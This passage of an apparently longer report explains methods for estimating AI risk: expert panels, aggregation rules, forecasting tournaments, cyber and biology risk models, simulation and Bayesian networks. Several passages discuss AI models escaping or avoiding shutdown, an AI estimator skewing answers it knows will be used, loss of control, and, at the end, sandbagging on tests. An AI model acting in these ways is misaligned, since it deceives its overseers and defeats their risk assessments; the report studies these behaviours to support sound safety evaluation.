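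The panel should include people with different kinds of expertise, because few people know everything the question requires. Jackson and colleagues report that experts who understand both AI and a field such as virology are especially rare, yet a developer most needs their estimates. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions over a year or two, may partly fill the gap, but it is unclear whether they can judge something as technical as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack. For a scenario about a stolen biology model, a developer might therefore invite virologists, security engineers, researchers who study terrorist groups, and a few superforecasters. Some researchers also use AI models as estimators, but this approach has its own problems.

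Each person then answers privately and writes down their reasons. A facilitator removes the names, sends everyone all the answers and reasons, and asks for revised estimates. The reasons matter more than the numbers at this stage. If one expert says 0.1% because she assumes that the network filter works, and another says 30% because he has seen it fail, the rest of the panel learns about the failure, which an average would have hidden. Finally, the facilitator combines the revised answers.

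Touzet and colleagues recommend training the experts first, so that events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. They also warn that a recent and dramatic failure can make similar failures seem more likely than they are. Earlier estimates in the briefing material may also skew experts' answers. In one large tournament, the background reading on AI listed seven previous estimates of the risk, four of them 5%. It is safer to give experts the evidence first, and other people's numbers only after they have recorded their own.

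### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

The Delphi technique, which began at the American research institute RAND as a tool for military forecasting, follows these steps almost exactly. The experts never meet, and they revise their answers, usually for two to four rounds, until they agree or their answers stop changing. Koessler and Schuett suggest using it before training a model. The panel would see the planned data, computing power and training method, along with the dangerous abilities of similar models, and predict which abilities will appear. Before a release, a panel could estimate how competitors will respond. OpenAI asked professional forecasters about this before launching GPT-4, and they predicted that delaying the launch would reduce competitive pressure.

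The main evidence for Delphi is a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright. Delphi was more accurate than simply averaging people's separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. It was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies, less accurate in one and equal in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it beats other structured procedures. This is a good record, but in many of the studies, students answered questions about facts that the researchers could look up, or about the near future. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of Delphi's long-term accuracy, a 30-year forecast about the mental health profession in the United States. The participants were right about whether 14 of 18 scenarios would happen, but if most of the scenarios were continuations of existing trends, someone who said "yes" every time might have done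 as well.

Delphi stops when the panel agrees, but agreement may mean either that the panel has found the best answer or that people with unusual views have got tired of defending them. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Anca Hanea, Mark Burgman and colleagues developed, doesn't require agreement. Experts answer privately, discuss their differences openly with a facilitator, and then answer privately again. The facilitator combines the second answers, usually with a simple average.

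To estimate a quantity under IDEA, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. A security engineer might say that staff take 10 to 20 minutes to answer an alarm at night, most likely 14, with 60% confidence. The analyst then converts each expert's range to a common confidence level by multiplying the distances from the best guess to both ends by the same factor. For 90% confidence, the engineer's factor is 90/60, which gives a range of 8 to 23 minutes. This adjustment is crude, but without it the analyst would be averaging cautious people's wide ranges with confident people's narrow ones as if they expressed the same level of confidence.

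Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert equal weight. The Dutch-based mathematician Roger Cooke proposed that experts should earn their weight instead. In his method, they also answer "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows and they do not. For each one, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values create four intervals, and for a well-calibrated expert the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares $p_i$, and call the shares that actually occur over $N$ seed questions $s_i$. The analyst calculates

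$$D = 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get a $D$ at least as large as the expert's. The analyst reads this probability from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a chosen cutoff get no weight.

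Suppose Alice and Ben are experts who each answer ten seed questions. The true answers fall into Alice's four intervals 1, 4, 5 and 0 times, which gives her a calibration score of 0.68. For Ben, the counts are 4, 1, 2 and 3, so seven of the ten true answers fall outside his 90% ranges, and his score is about 0.0001. The method is designed to penalise overconfidence heavily, so Alice gets more than 3,000 times Ben's weight even if his ranges are twice as informative.

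Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this in 2017 on 33 earlier panels by calculating the weights from some of the seed questions and scoring the combined estimates on the rest. Weighted combinations did better overall than equal weights in 26 panels. They did better because they gave narrower ranges, though they were somewhat less well calibrated than equal weights on the new questions. Whether weighting helps a developer depends on how similar the seed questions are to the one it needs answered. A virologist's estimates of how often laboratory procedures fail are probably a fair test of her judgement about one step in making a pathogen. Nobody has a remotely similar seed question for the probability that AI systems permanently disempower humanity.

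### Five answers and three totals

The rule for combining answers can matter more than the procedure that produced them. Take a panel whose five members give probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%. The arithmetic mean is 7.3%. A third option converts each probability $p_i$ to odds and takes their geometric mean, $G$, which the analyst then turns back into a probability:

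$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n} \qquad\qquad p = \frac{G}{1+G}$$

This gives 1.6%. If the company has decided not to release a model with a risk above 2%, the choice of rule determines whether it can release this one. The table shows how each rule's result changes when one person gives a more extreme answer.

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer is 60% instead of 30% | Lowest answer is one in a million instead of 0.1% |
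|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Arithmetic mean | 7.3% | 13.3% | 7.3% |

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the five experts understands the situation and the developer has no idea which. It also suits calculations of expected harm, because multiplying the mean probability by the number of deaths gives the same result as calculating expected deaths from each expert's probability and then averaging. The drawback is that the mean largely reflects one person's opinion, since the expert who said 30% contributes 6 of the 7.3 percentage points.

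The mean may also be too high for rare events. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes a tendency to overestimate the probability of rare events and to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, which can carry over into the combined figure. This is partly because errors near the end of a scale can be much larger in one direction than the other. If the true probability is 0.1%, an expert can be too low by at most 0.1 percentage points but too high by almost 100, and averaging does not cancel errors that are mostly in the same direction.

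The median limits the effect of an expert who misread the question or typed an extra zero. But a median of 1% would stay at 1% if the two experts with the highest estimates raised them to 90%, even if they were the only ones who had tested the model. The median is also unstable when a panel divides into camps. If six sceptics say 0.1% and five worried experts say 20%, the median is 0.1%, and replacing one sceptic with a worried expert raises it to 20%.

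The geometric mean of odds depends on the ratios between the experts' odds, so a move from 0.1% to 1% changes it about as much as a move from 1% to 10%. It also gives the same result whether the analyst updates on new evidence before or after combining the estimates. If a test result makes all five experts multiply their odds by ten, the combined figure is 14% either way. The arithmetic mean gives 26% if the analyst updates each expert's estimate first and 44% if the analyst combines them first. However, extremely small answers drag the geometric mean down, and a single answer of zero makes it zero.

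None of these rules is right for every purpose. A developer that might cause a catastrophe has good reason to use the mean, because it can't dismiss an expert who says 30% just because that expert is outnumbered. If that expert's reasons rest on a misunderstanding, the median is better. The developer should choose its main rule before it sees the answers and report the results of the others alongside it. Otherwise it can pick whichever rule gives a result below its limit.

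### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest test of expert judgement on these questions. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast dangers from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other sources. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money by persuading others. "Catastrophe" here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

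| Median forecast for the period to 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Forecasts of extinction from AI differed about eightfold, and four months of discussion hardly changed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this is easier to explain if participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed than if they were calmly weighing evidence, especially since no result would embarrass them for decades. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

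Another possible explanation is that the discussions weren't very good. One participant recalled that feedback from others often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he or she had forgotten almost everything. The Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. They debated in writing and on video calls for eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The debate was only partly responsible for the concerned group's drop, since three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention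 to AI after the release of GPT-4.

The size of this gap is weak evidence of how much experts in general disagree, since the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. But the exercise does show where the two groups differed. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They were also fairly close on whether AI would do humanity severe harm in the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. However, the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

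The groups also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's estimate. In one illustration, a person whose estimate is 25% thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening, and would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. One of the best actual cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. The sceptics said real demonstrations would move them more than theoretical arguments, so it would be worth asking them again now that AI agents have broken into company and government systems. Before a dangerous-capability test, a developer can similarly ask its panel how each possible result would change their estimates.

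### What short-term accuracy reveals

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the predictions. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability the groups assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
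|---|---|---|
| Language models' score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results are weak grounds for trusting the experts and ignoring the superforecasters, because they mostly reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected at everything. The experts did worse on green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable energy would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may simply expect faster change in their own fields than generalists do, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for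 hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. This is good evidence for combining answers, though it doesn't show that the median beats other ways of combining them. The evidence also comes from ordinary short-term questions, where an outlier is more likely to be mistaken than to have correctly predicted a catastrophe.

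The most important result for existential risk is that forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term danger. Cooke's method would therefore do little to settle the disagreement, even if its seed questions were about AI progress, because the experts it weighted most heavily would be spread across both sides. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030.

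When the Institute published these results, it was preparing a new panel that would repeatedly ask experts to predict AI progress, which could show whether they learn from such underestimates. A developer that asks experts whether something dangerous will be possible by 2028 should allow for the chance that they will again underestimate progress. It can avoid some of this problem by asking experts what would happen if a model had a given ability, and using its own test results to judge whether the model has it.

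### Percentages, odds and very small numbers

The Institute also asked members of the public how likely human extinction is by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples of unlikely events and then answered in the form "1 in so many". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Because both the format and the examples changed, we can't tell which caused the difference, but no other choice described in this section changes an estimate by nearly as much.

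An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, giving a personal view, thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this effect, because the experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still multiply an estimate by 750. Someone who believes extinction is "possible but very unlikely" may write 1% on one form and 1 in 100,000 on another, and feel that both express this belief.

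Other formats cause different problems. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), doctors marked their estimates about cancer of the oesophagus on a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. They found that the line gave them very little guidance, and when they put several marks on it, they seemed to space them so that they looked nice. Asking them to imagine 100 patients didn't work well either, because the disease is rare and few doctors could picture 100 patients with the same unusual features. Lotteries, like the one Kaplan and Garrick used to define probability, took too long and often described situations too strange to think about. Experts may find these formats even harder to use for existential risks from AI, because they have no experience of such a catastrophe, whereas the doctors had treated the disease.

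When a question is about a quantity, it may be better to ask experts for values than for probabilities. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compared the two approaches on 36 questions. In one format, forecasters gave the values that they thought the true answer had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. In the other, they gave probabilities for five fixed ranges. Asking for values measured forecasting skill more consistently across questions, so a developer using that format would need fewer questions to identify its better forecasters.

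For probabilities below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expected frequencies over percentages with decimals. It also advises against comparing "1 in 500" with "1 in 700", because some readers take the larger number to mean the larger risk. This advice is for people who present risks to others, but it also applies well to questionnaires. An expert could choose between 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 in a million, with the percentage printed beside each. A facilitator can also give half the panel percentages and the other half frequencies. If the two halves' estimates differ by a factor of 50, the panel doesn't have a stable opinion about the probability, and the facilitator should report that.

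### When the developer runs the panel

The people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for the company that built it, and many of them own shares in it. A high estimate could delay a release and cost them money. Few would lie, but the risk is so uncertain that a person can lower an estimate from 3% to 0.5% without feeling dishonest. Incentives can also raise estimates, since a safety team may get more staff and influence if the danger looks serious. Paying people for accuracy works for questions that resolve next year, but not for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the money.

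The tournament's organisers tried to address this problem by rewarding participants for predicting each other's answers. Those who predicted the answers most accurately gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgement, or they may only have understood what most participants thought. Such a reward could also encourage people to repeat the consensus.

A developer can hire an outside facilitator, withhold individual answers from managers, have panel members declare their financial interests, and report the staff's estimates separately from the outsiders'. If the staff's median is 0.2% and the outsiders' is 2%, a single combined figure hides an important difference. The staff's median might be lower because they own shares in the company or because they know the safeguards better, and the written reasons should help to show which.

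Outside experts have less to gain than a company's staff, but they also know less. Koessler and Schuett point out that outside experts often need confidential information, that some won't sign a non-disclosure agreement, and that a company may not trust even those who do with its most sensitive material. Asking outsiders conditional questions partly solves this. They might say that the chance of a serious attack is 2% if the model can guide a novice through a certain laboratory procedure, and 0.2% if it can't. If staff who have seen the tests think it 60% likely that the model can, the combined estimate is $0.6 \times 2\% + 0.4 \times 0.2\%$, or about 1.3%. But outsiders who haven't seen the tests can't notice if they were poor, so at least one independent person should have full access.

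Experts who agree to spend months debating existential risk are unlikely to be typical of their profession. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A company's own panel could be skewed towards higher estimates if it invites safety researchers who already worry about extinction, or towards lower ones if it invites engineers who joined the company because they don't worry about it.

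The choice of panel members matters most when experts disagree as widely as they do about existential risk from AI, because replacing a few members can change the combined estimate more than new evidence would. A developer can ask everyone it invites for a quick estimate before they decide whether to join. Comparing the estimates of those who join with the estimates of those who refuse or drop out would show roughly how much the panel's views differ from those of the people it was meant to represent.

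### Why record a number that may be wrong

Despite these problems, numerical probabilities reveal disagreements that words such as "low" or "moderate" can hide. Three managers can all agree that a risk is low while privately believing that its probability is 0.01%, 1% and 10%. Once they write these figures down, they can see that their estimates differ by up to a factor of 1,000 and find out why. They can also check later whose estimates were closest for the steps that had observable outcomes. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that people give numbers too much weight, particularly when they look precise. That is one reason to prefer words, but words make the uncertainty harder to see without removing it.

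Asking experts for numbers can also reveal agreement. Some of the sceptics in the 2023 project said that 1% was a high risk, and one wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. So although the two sides gave very different probabilities, some decisions would have been the same whichever side was right.

This is a reason to collect experts' estimates even if every one of them is badly calibrated, but it doesn't justify averaging them and treating the result as a measurement. If five experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 30%, with three below the company's limit of 2% and two well above it, the company can't claim that its experts found the risk acceptable.

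## Turning test results into estimates of harm

Developers test their models far more often than they estimate risk. A typical finding is that a model solved 60% of a set of hacking exercises, which describes a hazard rather than a risk. As Touzet and colleagues put it, capability scores are inputs to a risk model and not its output.

The risk from a model can change while its test score stays the same, for example when a developer opens the model to the public after offering it only to 50 vetted companies. The score can also rise without much effect on the risk if the main obstacle for most criminals is collecting money from victims. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations within a month. A test of the agent's hacking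 ability would not have measured how many victims one person could reach with its help.

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published a method for estimating harm from test results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six steps: choosing scenarios, splitting each into factors, estimating the risk without AI, picking indicators such as benchmarks, having experts link the indicators to the factors, and combining everything into a total.

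### Scenarios, factors and a baseline

No team can model every possible attack. Murray and colleagues describe each attack by its actor, its target and the type of attack, or "vector". They rank actors on a five-level RAND scale, from amateur hackers to the most capable states. Combining these levels with lists of targets and vectors gives 560 possibilities. They drop the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded military network, and favour attacks that are already common and that AI is likely to affect. Favouring common attacks makes data easier to find but leaves out attacks that only AI would make possible. They think this bias may be justified because they look just 12 months ahead, but it is harder to justify for existential risk, where the worst scenarios are all new.

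The second step splits each scenario into four factors. If $N$ groups each make $A$ attempts a year, each attempt succeeds with probability $P$, and a success does damage $D$, the expected annual harm is

$$H = N \times A \times P \times D$$

In an invented example, AI raises all four factors moderately.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
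| Groups | 20 | 30 | 50% | 28% |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 3 | 50% | 28% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 60% | 32% |
| Damage per success | $50 million | $60 million | 20% | 12% |
| Expected annual damage | $100 million | $432 million | 332% | 100% |

No factor rises by more than 60%, yet the expected damage more than quadruples. A developer that looked only at the chance of success, the factor closest to what its tests measure, would badly underestimate the change. Safeguards that brought this chance back down to 5% would still leave expected damage of $270 million a year. Because the factors multiply, the last column calculates each factor's share as the logarithm of its multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total multiplier.

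The chance of success usually depends on several steps, and the team has to decide how finely to divide them. Small steps are easier to match to a particular test. But a list of specific methods for getting into a network will miss some, whereas experts asked whether attackers will get in can draw on everything they know about such attacks. Murray and colleagues stop dividing once an expert could estimate the chance of success at each step.

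Third, the team estimates every factor as if attackers had no useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues start from historical rates and case studies, then ask a specialist to review the figures. They tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is a sensible check on a reviewer's attention, but it can't show that the other nine figures were right. The data are often poor, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims may hide successful attacks. Jackson and colleagues also expect the no-AI baseline to get harder to observe as attackers use AI in ways that nobody records. Eventually, researchers may have to recruit people for experiments to learn what they can do without AI.

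### Linking a benchmark to a factor

The best evidence for the fourth step would come from uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. These studies are expensive, and their results apply to one AI model that may soon be obsolete. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, which are cheap to run on every new model. They look for benchmarks that are relevant to the scenario, respected by researchers and still too hard for the best models.

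*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses two benchmarks with 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of security competition puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 60% later that year. At that pace, a benchmark soon becomes too easy to tell one model from the next, and the experts have to start again with a harder one.

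In the fifth step, the team ranks a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picks about five. For each task, experts assume it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, and estimate each factor for attackers who have that model. They might put the chance of success at 5% if the model can solve only the easiest of these tasks, 8% for the middle one and 15% for the hardest. The team can then estimate the factors for any new model by using its test result to interpolate between these points.

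This step is a lot of work for the experts. For one scenario with ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to make 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each, in both rounds of the IDEA procedure. The benchmarks also don't cover every relevant skill. Neither tests whether a model can deceive an employee, for example, so the experts had to guess this from its skill at technical puzzles.

### Monte Carlo simulation

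The sixth step combines the estimates. Each factor is uncertain, so the total should also be a range. Monte Carlo simulation finds this range by repeatedly drawing random values for the factors. Suppose the experts give these figures for the invented scenario with AI.

| Factor | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 30 | 60 | 33.3 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3.3 |
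| Chance of success | 4% | 8% | 20% | 9.3% |
| Damage per success | $30 million | $60 million | $200 million | $78.3 million |

A computer turns each row into a probability curve that peaks at the most likely value. It draws one value from each curve and multiplies the four. The first draw might be 24 groups, 2.5 attempts, 6% and $45 million, which gives $162 million. The second might be 38 groups, 4 attempts, 11% and $90 million, which gives $1.5 billion. The computer repeats this thousands of times. With these ranges, about a quarter of the results exceed $1 billion, so the team would report a 25% chance that the expected annual damage is above that level.

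The mean of the draws is about $810 million, almost twice the $432 million that comes from multiplying the most likely values. This is because every range extends further above the most likely value than below it. For the curve in this example, known as PERT, a range with lowest value $a$, most likely value $m$ and highest value $b$ has the mean

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

A team that multiplies everyone's best guesses will therefore usually underestimate the average harm.

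The example draws each factor independently, but real factors are seldom independent. Suppose one expert expects 10 groups with a 2% chance of success, and another expects 100 groups with a 20% chance. If each group makes one attempt, the first expects 0.2 successes and the second expects 20, an average of 10.1. Drawing each factor from either expert at random would give an average of only about 6. Murray and colleagues avoid this mixing by taking all the factors in a draw from the same expert. They still leave out some connections, such as the likelihood that a higher success rate will attract more attackers. Jackson and colleagues point out that the number of pairs that might be related rises from ten with five factors to 45 with ten, so modelling every connection soon requires more guesses than it is worth.

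The simulated range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the factors. It leaves out chance variation between years, such as two successful attacks in one year and 12 in another, so the damage in any one year could fall well outside the range.

### What the nine cyber models found

Murray and colleagues built nine cyber models and compared the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks. The table shows how the October 2025 AI changed expected annual damage.

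| Attackers, by RAND level | Scenario | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (amateurs) | Phishing | Largest increase |
| 2 | Theft of data | Increase |
| 2 | Sale of stolen access | Increase |
| 3 | Overloading an online service | Increase |
| 3 | Ransomware against smaller firms | Increase |
| 3 | Ransomware against large firms | Decrease |
| 4 | Disruption of a small infrastructure site | Increase |
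| 4 | Disruption of a large infrastructure site | Increase |
| 5 (the most capable states) | Espionage | Decrease |

The estimates were significantly higher still for the hypothetical AI. Except in phishing, there was no clear pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones. All four factors mattered, but their importance varied by scenario, so a developer couldn't have got the same results by tracking only one.

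The two decreases are surprising, since a skilled attacker can ignore an unhelpful tool. They seem to come largely from the way the estimates were made. AI models stood in for the experts in both scenarios, and they often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Suppose the baseline for damage runs from $10 million to $200 million, with $20 million most likely and a mean of $48 million. If the estimator then gives a range of $15 million to $40 million, with $22 million most likely, the mean drops to $24 million. Leaving out the worst cases halves the mean, even though the most likely value rises by 10%.

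All nine models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions push the estimates up. A developer could add a fifth factor for the chance that an attacker gets past its safeguards. Murray and colleagues left this factor out because determined attackers could still get round the safeguards of the leading AI models. They also advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

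### AI models as estimators

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. That was enough for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight scenarios, they relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible figures.

They also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware scenario, the only one where a comparison with people is possible. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound, so a panel that puts the number of groups, the attempts and the damage each at half the human figure will get an eighth of the human total. In the full model, the human experts' estimate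 of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's.

The simulated specialists agreed with one another more than the human experts did, possibly because one model was playing all of them. Unlike the humans, they did not become less certain as the hypothetical AI grew more capable. They also sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks, which is inconsistent because that AI could also solve all the easier ones. The humans made odd mistakes too. One gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task.

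This comparison can't show which panel was closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true figures. If the human experts were right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the estimator may be the same kind of system as the one under assessment. A model that inferred how its answers would be used could skew them, and a developer would have trouble noticing. For now, simulated panels seem most useful for trying out a risk model cheaply and finding which factors human experts should spend time on.

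### The 2025 biology forecasts

In a 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute linked a test to a harm more directly. It asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, by accident or on purpose. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4% when the experts also assumed safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

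Most of the experts expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. By the time the Institute published the study, it had already worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to run the test on OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. They found that the model matched the top team, so the condition for the risk the experts had been asked to forecast was already met.

The risk in 2025 was not necessarily 1.5%. An expert who expected the result in the 2030s may have been imagining a world with cheaper equipment and more trained biologists, and might have given a lower figure for 2025. If the experts had learned that a model had passed so soon, they might also have decided that the test was easier than they had thought. A developer that plans to use a conditional forecast should therefore ask for separate estimates of the risk if a model passes this year and if one passes in five years.

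Encouragingly, the experts estimated that safeguards would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI added. This is less reassuring if open models without safeguards catch up within about six months, as Casper said they do. Because the experts estimated only the overall outcome, the medians don't show whether they expected more attempts or a higher success rate. Luca Righetti's work, which Murray and colleagues cite, covers more of the steps between AI assistance and harm. He asked, for example, how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise if AI allowed an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

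### Bayesian networks for setting thresholds

A scenario model describes one kind of attack in detail. A regulator or a company's board may want to know whether, given all the evidence, the risk from an AI model has crossed a limit. Crossing it might trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. Jackson and colleagues propose estimating the probability that the limit has been crossed with a Bayesian network, the diagram of linked factors that can represent a shared cause. Their network covers the wider system, including defences.

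An invented example shows how such a network uses a test result. Before testing, a team thinks it 10% likely that its model would seriously help attackers. A model that would help passes the test 90% of the time, and one that wouldn't passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{helps} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 33\%$$

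Suppose the chance of more than $1 billion of damage in a year is 30% if the model helps attackers and 2% if it doesn't. When the model passes the test, the overall chance rises from 4.8% to 11.3%, which is over a limit of 10%. The team then learns that most likely targets have strong defences, which lowers the 30% to 20%. The overall chance falls to 8%, which is under the limit, although the model's test score hasn't changed. A fixed capability threshold could not have reflected the defences.

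The two approaches overlap, since Murray and colleagues also store their nine models as Bayesian networks. These networks are deliberately simple and can give the probability that a whole attack succeeds, but not the probability of one step given the success of another. A scenario model is better for finding the step where a safeguard would help most, while a broader network is better for combining different kinds of evidence into one answer. Neither handles feedback well, because the arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, so it can't show attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other.

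Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many current models give only lower bounds, because their scenarios cover only part of the risk. This matters little when comparing two safeguards, but a great deal when checking whether the risk is under a limit. If a team's scenarios add up to $400 million a year and cover half of the real risk, the true figure is $800 million, so the team can't claim to be under a $500 million limit.

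### Existential risk: no baseline and very heavy tails

The four factors apply fairly well to an attack with an engineered virus. Some groups might try one, they can make a certain number of attempts, and the damage can be counted in deaths. Murray and colleagues believe the method also applies to loss of control, because it still involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They are probably right about the steps, but loss of control lacks two of the other things the method needs.

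One problem is that the baseline rate of AI takeover is zero, because AI systems can't take over a world without AI, and any multiple of zero is still zero. The team therefore has to estimate the probability directly instead of adjusting a historical rate. Murray and colleagues had the same problem with amateurs sabotaging a uranium processing plant, which they assume doesn't happen now.

The other is the number of attempts. A developer could count the times it runs a model, but copies of one model are less independent than separate criminal groups. If each of 1,000 runs has an independent 0.1% chance of an escape attempt, there is a 63% chance of at least one attempt, probably by a single copy. If instead there is a 0.1% chance that training gave the model a lasting tendency to escape, there will most likely be no attempts, but if there are any, all 1,000 copies may try. Multiplying $N$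 by $A$ gives an average of one attempt in both cases, even though the second is much less likely to happen and much harder to contain.

The damage factor is hard to estimate even for ordinary cyberattacks, because a few events can do more harm than all the others combined. Statisticians often describe such heavy-tailed losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss greater than $x$ is $(x_0/x)^\alpha$, where $x_0$ is the smallest loss. The mean loss is $\alpha x_0/(\alpha-1)$ when $\alpha$ is greater than 1. The table shows the results for a smallest loss of $10 million.

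| $\alpha$ | Median loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $16 million | $30 million |
| 1.1 | $19 million | $110 million |
| 1.05 | $19 million | $210 million |

Between the last two rows, the mean nearly doubles while the typical loss hardly changes. An analyst could not determine which row is right from any realistic amount of data on ordinary attacks. At $\alpha = 1$ or below, the mean is infinite in theory. In practice, the number of people alive limits the loss, and the mean then depends mostly on the probability of the very worst outcomes.

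The curves in SaferAI's simulation stop at a maximum value, which keeps their means finite. If that maximum is $200 million, the simulation can never produce a larger loss, let alone an extinction. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates heavy-tailed risks, and recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately. An estimate of existential risk would depend on this separate model, which has to rely almost entirely on judgement.

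### If the model behaves differently during a test

Every estimate based on a test score assumes that the score reflects what the model can do. The score may be too low because the evaluators did not try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, or because the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

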